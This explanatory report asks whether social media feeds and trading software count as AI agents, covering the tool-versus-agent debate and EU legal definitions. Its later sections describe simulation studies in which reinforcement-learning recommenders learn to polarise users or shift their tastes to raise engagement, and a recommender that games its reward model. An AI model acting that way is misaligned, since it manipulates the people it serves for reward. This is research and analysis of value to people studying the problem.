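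In early 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world." The first successful version reduced the reach of objectionable posts, but users opened the app less often, so people at the company chose to use a weaker version. Edelson says in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design feeds, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable. At trading firms, managers likewise decide how much capital a model can use and how much risk it can take, and the firm bears the losses.

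However, Narayanan thinks the engineers who choose a feed's weights have very little control over its effects, because they are adjusting a few numbers in a system that includes millions of people reacting to one another. Facebook said the 2018 change was meant to show people more from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. This supports the agent view's reply that optimisation can produce outcomes nobody intended.

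That reply explains how a harmful result first comes about, but it is less convincing once managers have seen the result. When Facebook chose the weaker model, it knew the stronger one suppressed more of the material its users had called bad for the world.

### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether such software is a tool or an agent predates most of the evidence about feeds. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction while assessing a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines. He said both kinds of program first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

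Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought that practically all software worked this way or could easily be made to, and that a very advanced AI built as a tool would be much safer than one built as an agent.

By this test, a trading model that suggests purchases to a fund manager is a tool, but it becomes an agent when the firm connects it to an exchange, even if its forecasts stay the same. A feed is harder to classify. It shows things to a person, as a tool does, but the person doesn't see the scores or the posts ranked just too low to appear, and showing a post is itself the action the system has chosen. A feed that plays the next video automatically looks more like an agent. But Karnofsky's distinction depends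 on who carries out the action, so a program can be an agent in his sense and still optimize only for the next click.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, replied that competition pushes tools toward agency. Gwern's first reason is speed. If a human takes up half the time needed for each decision in high-frequency trading, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. A firm that removes the human can go much faster, but when something goes wrong, people may not be able to step in before the losses mount. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

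Gwern also argues that agents get better results than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so in principle it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. This assumes that it has enough data to learn when not to act. One example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the later effects of recommendations. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

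That remark counts against the claim that recommenders only predict. But the pressure toward agency doesn't always produce agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, and X's 2026 formula still scores one post at a time.

### The company as the agent

Gwern also disputes that Google Maps is just a tool. Gwern writes that Google is doubtless always running A/B tests on it, giving randomly chosen users a different version and comparing the results. Its directions change the traffic, as in Leonia, and drivers' phones report the result back to Google. Engineers designed Maps as a tool, but Gwern calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent" because it pursues more usage and advertising revenue.

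This suggests a middle view, in which the agent is the company together with its software. The company supplies much of what the ranker lacks. Suppose one version of a feed gets ten clicks per visit and brings 60% of users back the next day, while another gets nine clicks and brings back 66%. A ranker that optimises only for the next click would favour the first, but staff who run an A/B test and care about return visits will keep the second. After thousands of such tests, the feed may be very good at bringing people back, even though no part of the software planned for it. The test results alone don't show whether people returned because they liked the feed more or because it had changed their habits.

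The combined agent also has limits. Narayanan points out that six months is too long to wait for the results of most tests, so companies seldom learn about slower effects. Facebook did run one test for a year and found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but eventually reduced it. Harm to society is even harder to detect, because a weaker democracy affects both groups in a test equally.

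Organisations shaped people's decisions long before computers did. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes markets and bureaucracies as systems that condense what many people know and want into something simpler, such as a price, and influence those people in turn. Newspapers and casinos also studied their customers and kept what worked. If the company is the agent, feeds look more like a faster, more personal version of these older practices than like the first powerful AI agents.

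That description fits less well when people do less of the work. Some companies use bandit methods to run tests and adjust the feed automatically, and Kuaishou has replaced a hand-tuned scoring formula with a learned one. These changes move decisions from staff to software, although managers still choose what the tests reward.

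## Whether they meet the definitions of artificial intelligence

It is easier to check whether the software is AI than whether the agent is the software or the company, and the software may be AI in either case. Feeds on large platforms qualify as AI under most definitions in common use. Trading software varies more, because much of it follows fixed rules written by people.

### Textbooks and official definitions

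*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, is built around the rational agent, which chooses the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in. A feed easily fits this definition. It takes in a user's history and a set of candidate posts and ranks the posts, and its performance measure is something like X's weighted sum. A trading model takes in prices and sends orders, and its measure is profit after costs and risk.

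The term "agent" is broad enough to include Russell's thermostat. Russell and Norvig therefore say that AI is concerned with the more interesting end of the range, where systems have substantial computing power and make non-trivial decisions. Where that end begins is a judgement call, but a system that picks 35 posts from a few thousand whenever someone opens an app would qualify on any reasonable reading.

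In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth call recommenders "the most commercial offshoot of AI" and say these systems use a diverse collection of AI tools. They quote a team writing about Netflix's system, who found that deep learning does best on some recommendation tasks and other methods do best on others, so different rows of the Netflix homepage come from different models. Whether a recommender is AI may therefore have to be judged for each part separately. One row may come from a neural network, while another lists the ten most-watched titles in the country, which requires only counting.

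The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It intends this to cover both machine learning and knowledge-based methods, which reason from facts and rules that experts supplied. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses very similar wording. One difference is that the Act requires an AI system to have some autonomy, while the OECD says only that autonomy varies between systems.

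These official definitions depend on how a system produces its outputs, while Russell and Norvig's depends on how well its actions score on the performance measure. The Act would cover a machine-learned recommender even if its recommendations were poor. A hand-written program that trades very well could be a rational agent and still fall outside the Act.

### The seven elements in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy" and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has explicit or implicit objectives and uses its input to infer what outputs to produce. The Act names four kinds of output: content, predictions, decisions and recommendations. These outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of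 an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Feeds and trading models easily meet the requirement to be machine-based, since they run on computers. The autonomy requirement is nearly as easy to meet. The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, and a program that needs someone to type in the data still qualifies if it works out the answer on its own. A trading model that a fund manager consults once a day therefore meets this requirement.

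Adaptiveness means the system keeps learning while in use, and the word "may" in the Act's definition makes this optional. A ranker whose weights stay fixed until it is next trained can therefore be AI. The Act is looser here than Harari, who thinks AI has to learn and change by itself.

A system's objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function or cumulative reward that the developer writes into it, or implicit in its training data and behaviour. The Commission distinguishes the objective from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. In Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for example, the stated purpose was to show people more from friends and family, but the objective was a weighted sum of reactions.

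The four kinds of output overlap. A forecast that a share will rise is a prediction, a suggestion to buy it is a recommendation, and an order sent to the exchange without anyone's approval is a decision. The Commission says that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically, which seems to cover a feed that plays the next video by itself.

The Commission counts digital spaces and data flows as environments, so a recommender meets the requirement that its outputs can influence an environment if it can rearrange the posts on a screen. It does not need to change anyone's mind or even get a click. The requirement therefore demands much less than the kind of influence on people that critics and defenders of feeds disagree about.

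The remaining criterion is inference, which is almost the only one that separates AI from other software. A recital to the Act (an introductory passage that explains its aims) excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to how the system is built. Developers must have built it with AI techniques, either machine learning or methods that reason from encoded knowledge. The Commission names personalised content recommendation as one use of reinforcement learning.

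However, the Commission does not treat every recommender as AI. It says that AI-based recommenders can draw on large amounts of data, personalise heavily and adapt in real time to what users do. It excludes recommenders that rely on static rules and limited data, which can rarely do these things.

The word "solely" means that hand-written rules don't take a system out of the definition if another part of it is learned. X's scoring formula, for example, combines hand-set weights with a neural network's predictions, and a trading system may feed a learned forecast into a textbook formula for position size.

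### Where the Commission draws the line

The Commission excludes several kinds of software that can look like AI. One is basic data processing, such as sorting or filtering a database by fixed criteria. Another is what it calls simple prediction systems. It gives the example of a program that always forecasts a share's price as the historical average.

Few people would call that program AI, but the Commission gives an odd reason for excluding it. It says a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical learning rule can match its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Suppose a share ended the last five years at $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60. The average, $40, is a poor forecast for a share that costs $60 today, and any sensible model would beat it.

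But forecasters usually predict returns rather than prices, and the average past return is hard to beat as a forecast. In 2008 the finance professors Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal found that most well-known predictors of US stock market returns would not have helped an investor do better than that average. Taken literally, the Commission's test would count a large neural network as AI only while its forecasts beat the average. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, since its examples are all programs that do little more than compute an average.

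The most disputed exclusion concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that many click predictors have used. The method multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the model starts every post at −3, adds 1.5 if the user follows the account and adds 0.8 if the user has liked its posts before. A post that meets both conditions has a total of −0.7 and a click probability of 33%. A post that meets neither stays at −3 and has a click probability of 5%. Training found the three values that best fitted past clicks, without anyone choosing them.

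In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission excludes from the definition systems for improving mathematical optimisation, or for speeding up and approximating established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Its examples are machine learning that speeds up physics simulations or helps a satellite operator allocate bandwidth. It adds that long-established use may indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing.

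The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to this in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It was responding to an earlier version, but the July text keeps the passages it quoted. ICCL argues that the paragraph excludes logistic regression only when people use it to make optimisation run better, so a logistic model that helps decide who gets public benefits would still be AI. It supports this reading with the Commission's own distinction between tuning a system's computing performance and adjusting the model that makes its decisions.

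ICCL also argues that the Commission's position contradicts the Act. According to the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL considers any one of these sufficient. Yet the Commission says some models can infer without going beyond basic data processing. ICCL also calls it "bizarre" to consider how long a method has been in use, and objects to the performance test on similar grounds.

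ICCL has the stronger argument about age, because the definition depends on how a system produces its outputs, not on how long its method has existed. ICCL's reading of the logistic regression passage is also more sensible, since a click model learns from data and then determines what people see. But the passage is badly written, and a company could quote it to argue that a simple ranker falls outside the Act.

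### Ten cases

The table shows whether five ways of ordering items and five pieces of trading software would fit the definition in Article 3(1), as the Commission interprets it. It does not address whether EU law applies where each system runs.

| System | Where its output comes from | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Sorts posts by time | No. A person wrote the rule |
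| Best-seller list | Counts sales and sorts by the total | No. This is basic data processing |
| Matrix factorisation | Learns numbers for each user and item from past ratings | Yes, unless its age counts against it |
| Logistic click model | Learns a weight for each input from past clicks | Probably, but the guidelines are unclear |
| Deep ranker | A neural network learns from records of user behaviour | Yes |
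| Moving-average rule | Buys when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one | No, if a person chose the two periods |
| Fixed execution schedule | Splits an order into equal pieces at set times | No |
| Learned price forecaster | Fits a model to past market data | Yes, if it does more than compute an average |
| Reinforcement-learning trader | Learns from trial and error which orders earn the most reward | Yes |
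| Nasdaq's learned order type | Reinforcement learning adjusts a waiting time | Yes |

Matrix factorisation gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If a user's numbers are 0.8 and 0.2 and a film's are 5 and 1, the predicted rating is 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come as close as possible to the ratings users have already given, and the model can then predict the missing ratings. This is machine learning by any ordinary standard. But the method became famous during the Netflix Prize contest of 2006 to 2009, so anyone who takes the Commission's remark about long use seriously could argue that it is now too old to count as AI.

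The logistic click model is closely related to the deep ranker below it in the table, since many deep rankers end with the same formula for turning a total into a probability. Engineers choose the inputs to the logistic model, while the neural network learns useful combinations of its inputs. Classifying only one of them as AI would separate two systems that do the same job on the same data, and users might not notice which one ranked their feed.

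The moving-average rule is hard to classify. An analyst who compares the 50-day average with the 200-day average out of habit is following a human rule. If a program instead tests thousands of pairs of periods on old prices and keeps the most profitable pair, the two numbers come from data, which is a very limited form of learning. The Commission allows for excluding systems that infer only "in a narrow manner", so the rule probably still falls outside the definition, but it differs from a small learned forecaster only in degree.

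A Nasdaq order type shows how narrow an AI system's task can be. According to The Star's *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven order type* (2023), the exchange introduced an order in 2018 that lets investors with longer horizons trade with one another after a wait of 10 milliseconds. The newer version uses reinforcement learning to adjust the wait to market conditions, with the aim of filling more of each order on better terms. Nasdaq (2023) announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had approved it, and called it the first AI-powered order type on an exchange. The software controls only the length of the wait, not which shares to trade or whether to buy, but it can fairly be called AI because it has an objective and learns how to pursue it.

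### Why people stop calling a method AI

The Commission's remark about long-established methods turns an old habit, which researchers call the AI effect, into official guidance. People think a task needs intelligence until a machine can do it, then decide that the machine was only calculating. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, reportedly complained that people stop calling a system AI once it works.

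For decades, researchers treated chess as a central test of machine intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a function that its engineers had largely designed by hand. The Commission now uses a chess program of much the same design as an example of a classical heuristic, which it places outside the definition because it applies set rules and doesn't learn from data. This seems to contradict the Commission's list, a few pages earlier, of techniques that do count, which includes search methods and early medical expert systems.

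A method's age is a poor basis for deciding whether it counts as AI, because a ranking method that reaches a billion people still reaches them after it stops seeming impressive. Excluding some methods is still reasonable. If "AI" covered every regression in every spreadsheet, the term would be of little use to a regulator deciding where to look.

Neither the OECD nor the EU definition requires an AI system to perform a wide range of tasks, though people sometimes take "narrow" to mean "not AI". Most of the Commission's examples are narrow, including spam filters, fraud detectors and a robot arm that grasps objects. The Act also has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which would make little sense if all AI had to be general-purpose.

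So someone can see feeds as narrow tools without denying that they are AI, as Narayanan does. Calling feeds AI also doesn't support the view that they are powerful agents, since a spam filter is AI too.

### How much the label decides in law

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, that would have added the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the EU's AI Act's list of high-risk AI systems. The companies would have faced the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The proposal covered only recommendations of user-generated content, so it would have applied to Facebook's feed but not Netflix's homepage.

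The final Act dropped this item. It kept the neighbouring one, on AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but an ordinary feed would not normally meet that description. A company can therefore agree that its feed is AI and take on few duties as a result. The Commission says in its guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, has since amended the Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and leaves the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. It also makes the AI Office, a body within the Commission, solely responsible for enforcing the Act against providers of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Whether a platform's ranker is AI therefore affects who supervises it, although the AI Office can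 enforce only the duties the Act imposes.

Whether a system counts as AI matters most for the Act's outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and the first is harmful manipulation and deception by AI. This ban doesn't cover systems that aren't AI, even manipulative ones. A recommender that is AI would break it by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distorted people's decisions and caused, or were likely to cause, significant harm. Getting someone to watch one more video would not meet these conditions.

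Most of the EU's rules for feeds are in a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It defines a recommender by its function, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to decide its order or prominence. Even a chronological feed meets this definition, though it isn't AI. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their recommenders create and offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

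China took a similar approach. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, apply to personalised recommendation, ranking, search, filtering, scheduling and the generation of content, whether or not the software learned from data. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the examples of TikTok choosing videos, the delivery company Meituan setting its workers' hours, and the travel site Ctrip showing prices for flights and hotels. Companies must give users a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, an article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this requirement as a global precedent.

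Financial regulators also look mainly at function. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, describes a trading algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules" that automatically sets at least one parameter of an order, such as the price, quantity or timing. The algorithm doesn't have to learn. A program that splits a $5 million order into 100 pieces of $50,000 and sends one a minute qualifies, as does a moving-average rule that places its own orders. A program that sets the quantity of each order still qualifies if a trader has to approve the orders.

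ESMA's description and the AI Act's definition therefore cover different systems. The fixed schedule is algorithmic trading but not AI. A neural network used to identify shares that look cheap is AI, but it isn't algorithmic trading if a trader sets the whole order and executes it by hand. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, but this doesn't show that Harris is right to claim that AI does most of the trading, because the algorithms need not be AI.

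A trading system that is also AI has to comply with the AI Act, but the Act adds little. ESMA notes that trading isn't on the Act's high-risk list, although the EU reviews the list every year. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, contrasts trading with credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which are on the list.

Learning does create some extra work under existing trading rules. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS observes that many AI tools may not be explainable, which would be a problem for a firm that uses a deep network but not for one that uses a fixed schedule.

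## Whether they learn to change people or only to predict them

A feed can meet every legal definition of AI and still only learn what people already like. Russell's argument requires that training produce a system that picks posts because of how they will change the person who sees them. Computer scientists have defined this difference precisely and tested it in simulations.

### A test for agency

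*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

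Their main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90% of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest, so heading right gives it a 70% chance of the cheese and heading left gives it 30%. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts heading left, which is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

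A thermostat fails this test, although Russell's looser definition counts it as an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning the same way, because a trained model that no longer learns can't adapt, but training in a different world would have produced a different model. Companies keep retraining their feeds, so it makes sense to apply the test to the model and its training together.

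A system can pass the test for one effect but not another. Software that splits a large share order into pieces is an agent with respect to the share price, because its designers would have it send the whole order at once if orders didn't move prices. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks is an agent with respect to clicks, because it would stop showing outrage if people stopped clicking on it. The dispute is over whether feeds are agents with respect to people's preferences. One way to pose the question is to ask whether training would produce different recommendations in a world where posts get the same clicks today but never change what anyone wants tomorrow. If it would, the real feed is choosing posts partly for their effect on preferences.

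*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test of Kenton and colleagues for giving a yes-or-no answer when agency comes in degrees, and for being too theoretical to apply. The answer can also change when a researcher diagrams essentially the same situation differently. These criticisms are fair, but the thought experiment still distinguishes between two objectives that companies use.

### A feed that plans and a feed that drifts

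A myopic ranker picks the item *a* that maximises

P(click now | user's history, *a*)

A long-horizon system picks the policy that maximises the expected value of

*r*₁ + *g* × *r*₂ + *g*² × *r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward in the first round (1 for a click, 0 otherwise) and *g* is the discount factor. Tomorrow's preferences don't appear in the first formula. In the second, a change in what the user wants affects every later reward.

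Suppose a feed chooses in each round between varied content and outrage. The user clicks on varied content with probability 0.30. Outrage starts at 0.25, but each showing raises its probability by 0.03, up to a maximum of 0.60. Over 20 rounds, showing only varied content yields 6.0 expected clicks, while showing only outrage yields 9.78. Outrage is behind after four rounds, with 1.18 expected clicks to 1.20, but ahead after five, with 1.55 to 1.50.

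A system that counts all 20 rounds equally therefore shows outrage from the start. If outrage stayed at 0.25 however often the user saw it, the system would show varied content instead, so it passes the test for agency with respect to the user's interest in outrage. The choice also depends on the discount factor *g*. When *g* is 0.6, later clicks count for so little that varied content scores narrowly higher and the system shows that, but when *g* is 0.7 it shows outrage.

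A myopic ranker given these probabilities shows varied content in the first round, because 0.30 is higher than 0.25. It would do so whether or not seeing outrage makes people more likely to click on it later. But real rankers have to estimate click probabilities by showing people different content. If this one happens to show outrage twice, the probability of a click on outrage rises to 0.31. That is higher than 0.30, so once the ranker has learned the new probability, it shows outrage in every later round, and the click rate climbs to 0.60.

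This is likely to happen by chance, given enough rounds. If the ranker tries a random item in one round out of ten, and half of those items are outrage, it has about a 26% chance of showing outrage at least twice within 20 rounds. Within 100 rounds the chance is 96%, assuming the effect of each showing doesn't fade.

A myopic ranker therefore has no incentive to change people, but it can still change them without planning to. The user ends up with the same appetite for outrage under both systems, although only the long-horizon one selected outrage for its effect on the user. The same drift would happen with gardening videos if people's taste for them grew at the same rate.

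### What happened in simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a system meant to be myopic can start to act as if it were not. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. A myopic learner gets no credit for making people easier to predict, so that incentive is normally hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues suspected that an outer loop, a second learning process that tunes the first, could reveal the incentive.

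One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set *g* to 0, so only the current round counted and the program should defect.

Programs that learned by ordinary methods did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. A program that had been cooperating entered the scoring round with an advantage, so population-based training was more likely to copy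 it.

Setting *g* to 0 wasn't always enough, even without an outer loop. A program using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimates therefore credited the current move with some of the reward produced by the previous one.

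Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed in which seeing a topic always makes a user more interested in it, and users come back less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, and they changed users' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, they changed interests more than ordinary recommenders did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

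In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a system that does plan ahead. By their definition, which applies the thought experiment above to a feed, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations never affected preferences.

Their simulated feed recommends 30 articles to each user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users favor their own side more. This is a simplified version of an effect that some studies have found on social media. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one.

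A Q-learning recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which got fewer clicks but made these users more partisan. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't become polarised in this model, and the recommender showed them what they liked.

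The tampering policy got only about as many clicks as a crude rule that recommended sources at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one. Yet the recommender learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A small gain can be enough for a learner to find such a policy when it can practise on simulated users for as long as it needs, but real platforms have noisier data and much less room to experiment.

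Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement from them.

The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon recommender fell to −0.08 and the myopic one to 1.99. Users were more engaged, but with items that would not have appealed to them before. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less far.

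These results all come from simulations in which researchers wrote the rule for how content changes people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted. The simulations are good evidence that standard training methods can find and exploit such a rule, but they don't show how much real people change or whether a system would gain by changing them.

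Real people may also resist having their preferences changed, which none of the earlier simulated users could do. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much.

### What platforms have deployed

By 2018, YouTube was using REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning method that Gwern cites. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that learns to maximise the sum of rewards for user actions, such as clicking on videos and watching them, over the next 4–10 hours. It is one of many models that select candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks.

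This system is designed for a long horizon, but 4–10 hours is much shorter than the months or years over which people's politics usually change. Training can still reward the system for changing a viewer's tastes if the change starts to increase its reward the same evening, even if the change then lasts for years.

Chen and colleagues tested their improvements on live users. Adding data from more exploratory recommendations increased viewing time by 0.07%. Adjusting training to account for YouTube recommending a page of videos rather than one increased it by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each test compared one component with a control that kept changing, so the gains can't be added together.

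The two versions in each of these tests also used the same reward, so the results show little about how much YouTube gained from looking further ahead, which is what matters for Russell's argument. Google engineers have separately compared long-horizon recommendations with myopic ones on live YouTube traffic and reported that the long-horizon ones significantly increased engagement.

Kuaishou's system for bringing users back is a clearer case of long-horizon training. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to minimise

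*T*₁ + *g* × *T*₂ + *g*² × *T*₃ + …

where *T*₁ is the time between the end of the first visit and the start of the second, *T*₂ is the next such gap, and so on. They set *g* to 0.95, so the twentieth gap counts for 38% as much as the first.

Kuaishou's system chooses videos indirectly, by setting the eight weights used to combine other models' predictions of watch time, likes, comments and five other reactions. It sets new weights each time a user requests videos, based on the user's profile and recent behaviour, and the app then shows the six highest-scoring videos. At X, people set one set of such weights by hand for all users.

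In a live test against an automated search for good weights, the system's advantage grew for about 100 days. By then users were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the share who came back the next day was up by 0.053%. Kuaishou fully launched the system, though these effects are small. The system and its training are an agent with respect to return visits under Kenton and colleagues' test, because training would not favor these weights if the choice of videos had no effect on when people came back.

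It's less clear whether the system is also an agent with respect to preferences. Its eight weights give it only crude control over someone's tastes. They let it favour videos that provoke comments over videos that people watch to the end, but they don't let it pick a topic or a political side. Cai and colleagues measured how often users came back, but not what those users wanted.

Many newer systems use reinforcement learning without accounting for future rewards. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), from Kuaishou and a Chinese university, use it to improve the choice of the next item, with rewards from a fixed "teacher" model. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say that deployed systems such as OneRec learn to match their reward model instead of optimising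 long-term reward.

This creates a different problem, reward hacking, in which a recommender learns to score well on the reward model rather than satisfy the user. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) identifies this as a potential weakness of the first OneRec and addresses it by also training on users' real feedback. The new version raised time spent by 0.467% in Kuaishou's main app and 0.741% in its lighter one.

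Matveev and colleagues, who mostly work at the Russian technology company VK, trained a recommender on the total reward over a listening session, using a public dataset of music listening. Its estimated reward per session was higher than that of models trained only on immediate reward. The researchers haven't reported testing it on live users.

| System | What training rewards | How far ahead it looks | Tested on live users? |
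|---|---|---|---|
| X's ranking model | Accurate predictions of reactions to a post | Not beyond that post | Yes |
| OneRec's preference reward | A high score from the reward model | Not beyond that video | Yes |
| YouTube's REINFORCE model | Clicks, watch time and similar signals | 4–10 hours | Yes |
| Kuaishou's retention system | Short gaps between visits | Many visits, with *g* at 0.95 | Yes |
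| VK's music recommender | Likes and how much of a track people play | One session | No |

Narayanan is right that many rankers don't plan ahead, but YouTube and Kuaishou have both run live systems that do, each planning over a different length of time.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

A/B tests can reward long-run effects that no ranker planned, as with the return visits described earlier. The same could happen with preferences. Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers that choose between showing varied content and outrage. Version A never experiments, while version B shows every new user outrage twice to see how they react. If the test ends after four rounds, version A wins by 1.20 clicks to 1.18. If it runs for 20 rounds, version B wins by 9.78 to 6.0, and the company adopts it. Running the test for longer favors long-run effects, as a longer planning horizon would, though the engineers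 may know only that B got more clicks.

Population-based training works much like A/B testing but faster. It compares versions of a program, copies the best performers and varies them again. The analogy is an inference, since Krueger and colleagues studied programs rather than companies. In their experiments, population-based training revealed hidden incentives most often when it compared many copies at frequent intervals, whereas a company compares fewer versions over weeks or months.

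But platforms can detect very small effects. Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% improvement in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms. Part of the search is also automatic. Kuaishou's retention system outperformed a method that repeatedly tries sets of ranking weights and moves toward those that work best, and Cai and colleagues say this method is widely used in the industry.

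Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among different copies of the environment. If a learner changed one environment, the next learner there got the benefits. A company could do the same by repeatedly reassigning users between versions A and B, so that A would get some of the clicks resulting from B's influence on users. The rotation largely worked in the simple tests but not in the toy news feed. Reassigning users would also spoil a retention test, which has to keep people in the same group to find out whether they come back.

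### Whether anyone has caught a live system doing it

To show that a live system changes people because doing so increases its reward, researchers would need evidence that users' preferences changed in ways they otherwise wouldn't have, and that this increased the reward. They would also have to show that training would have produced different recommendations if preferences had stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou don't show whether those systems learned to change preferences, because they report viewing and return visits without measuring preferences separately.

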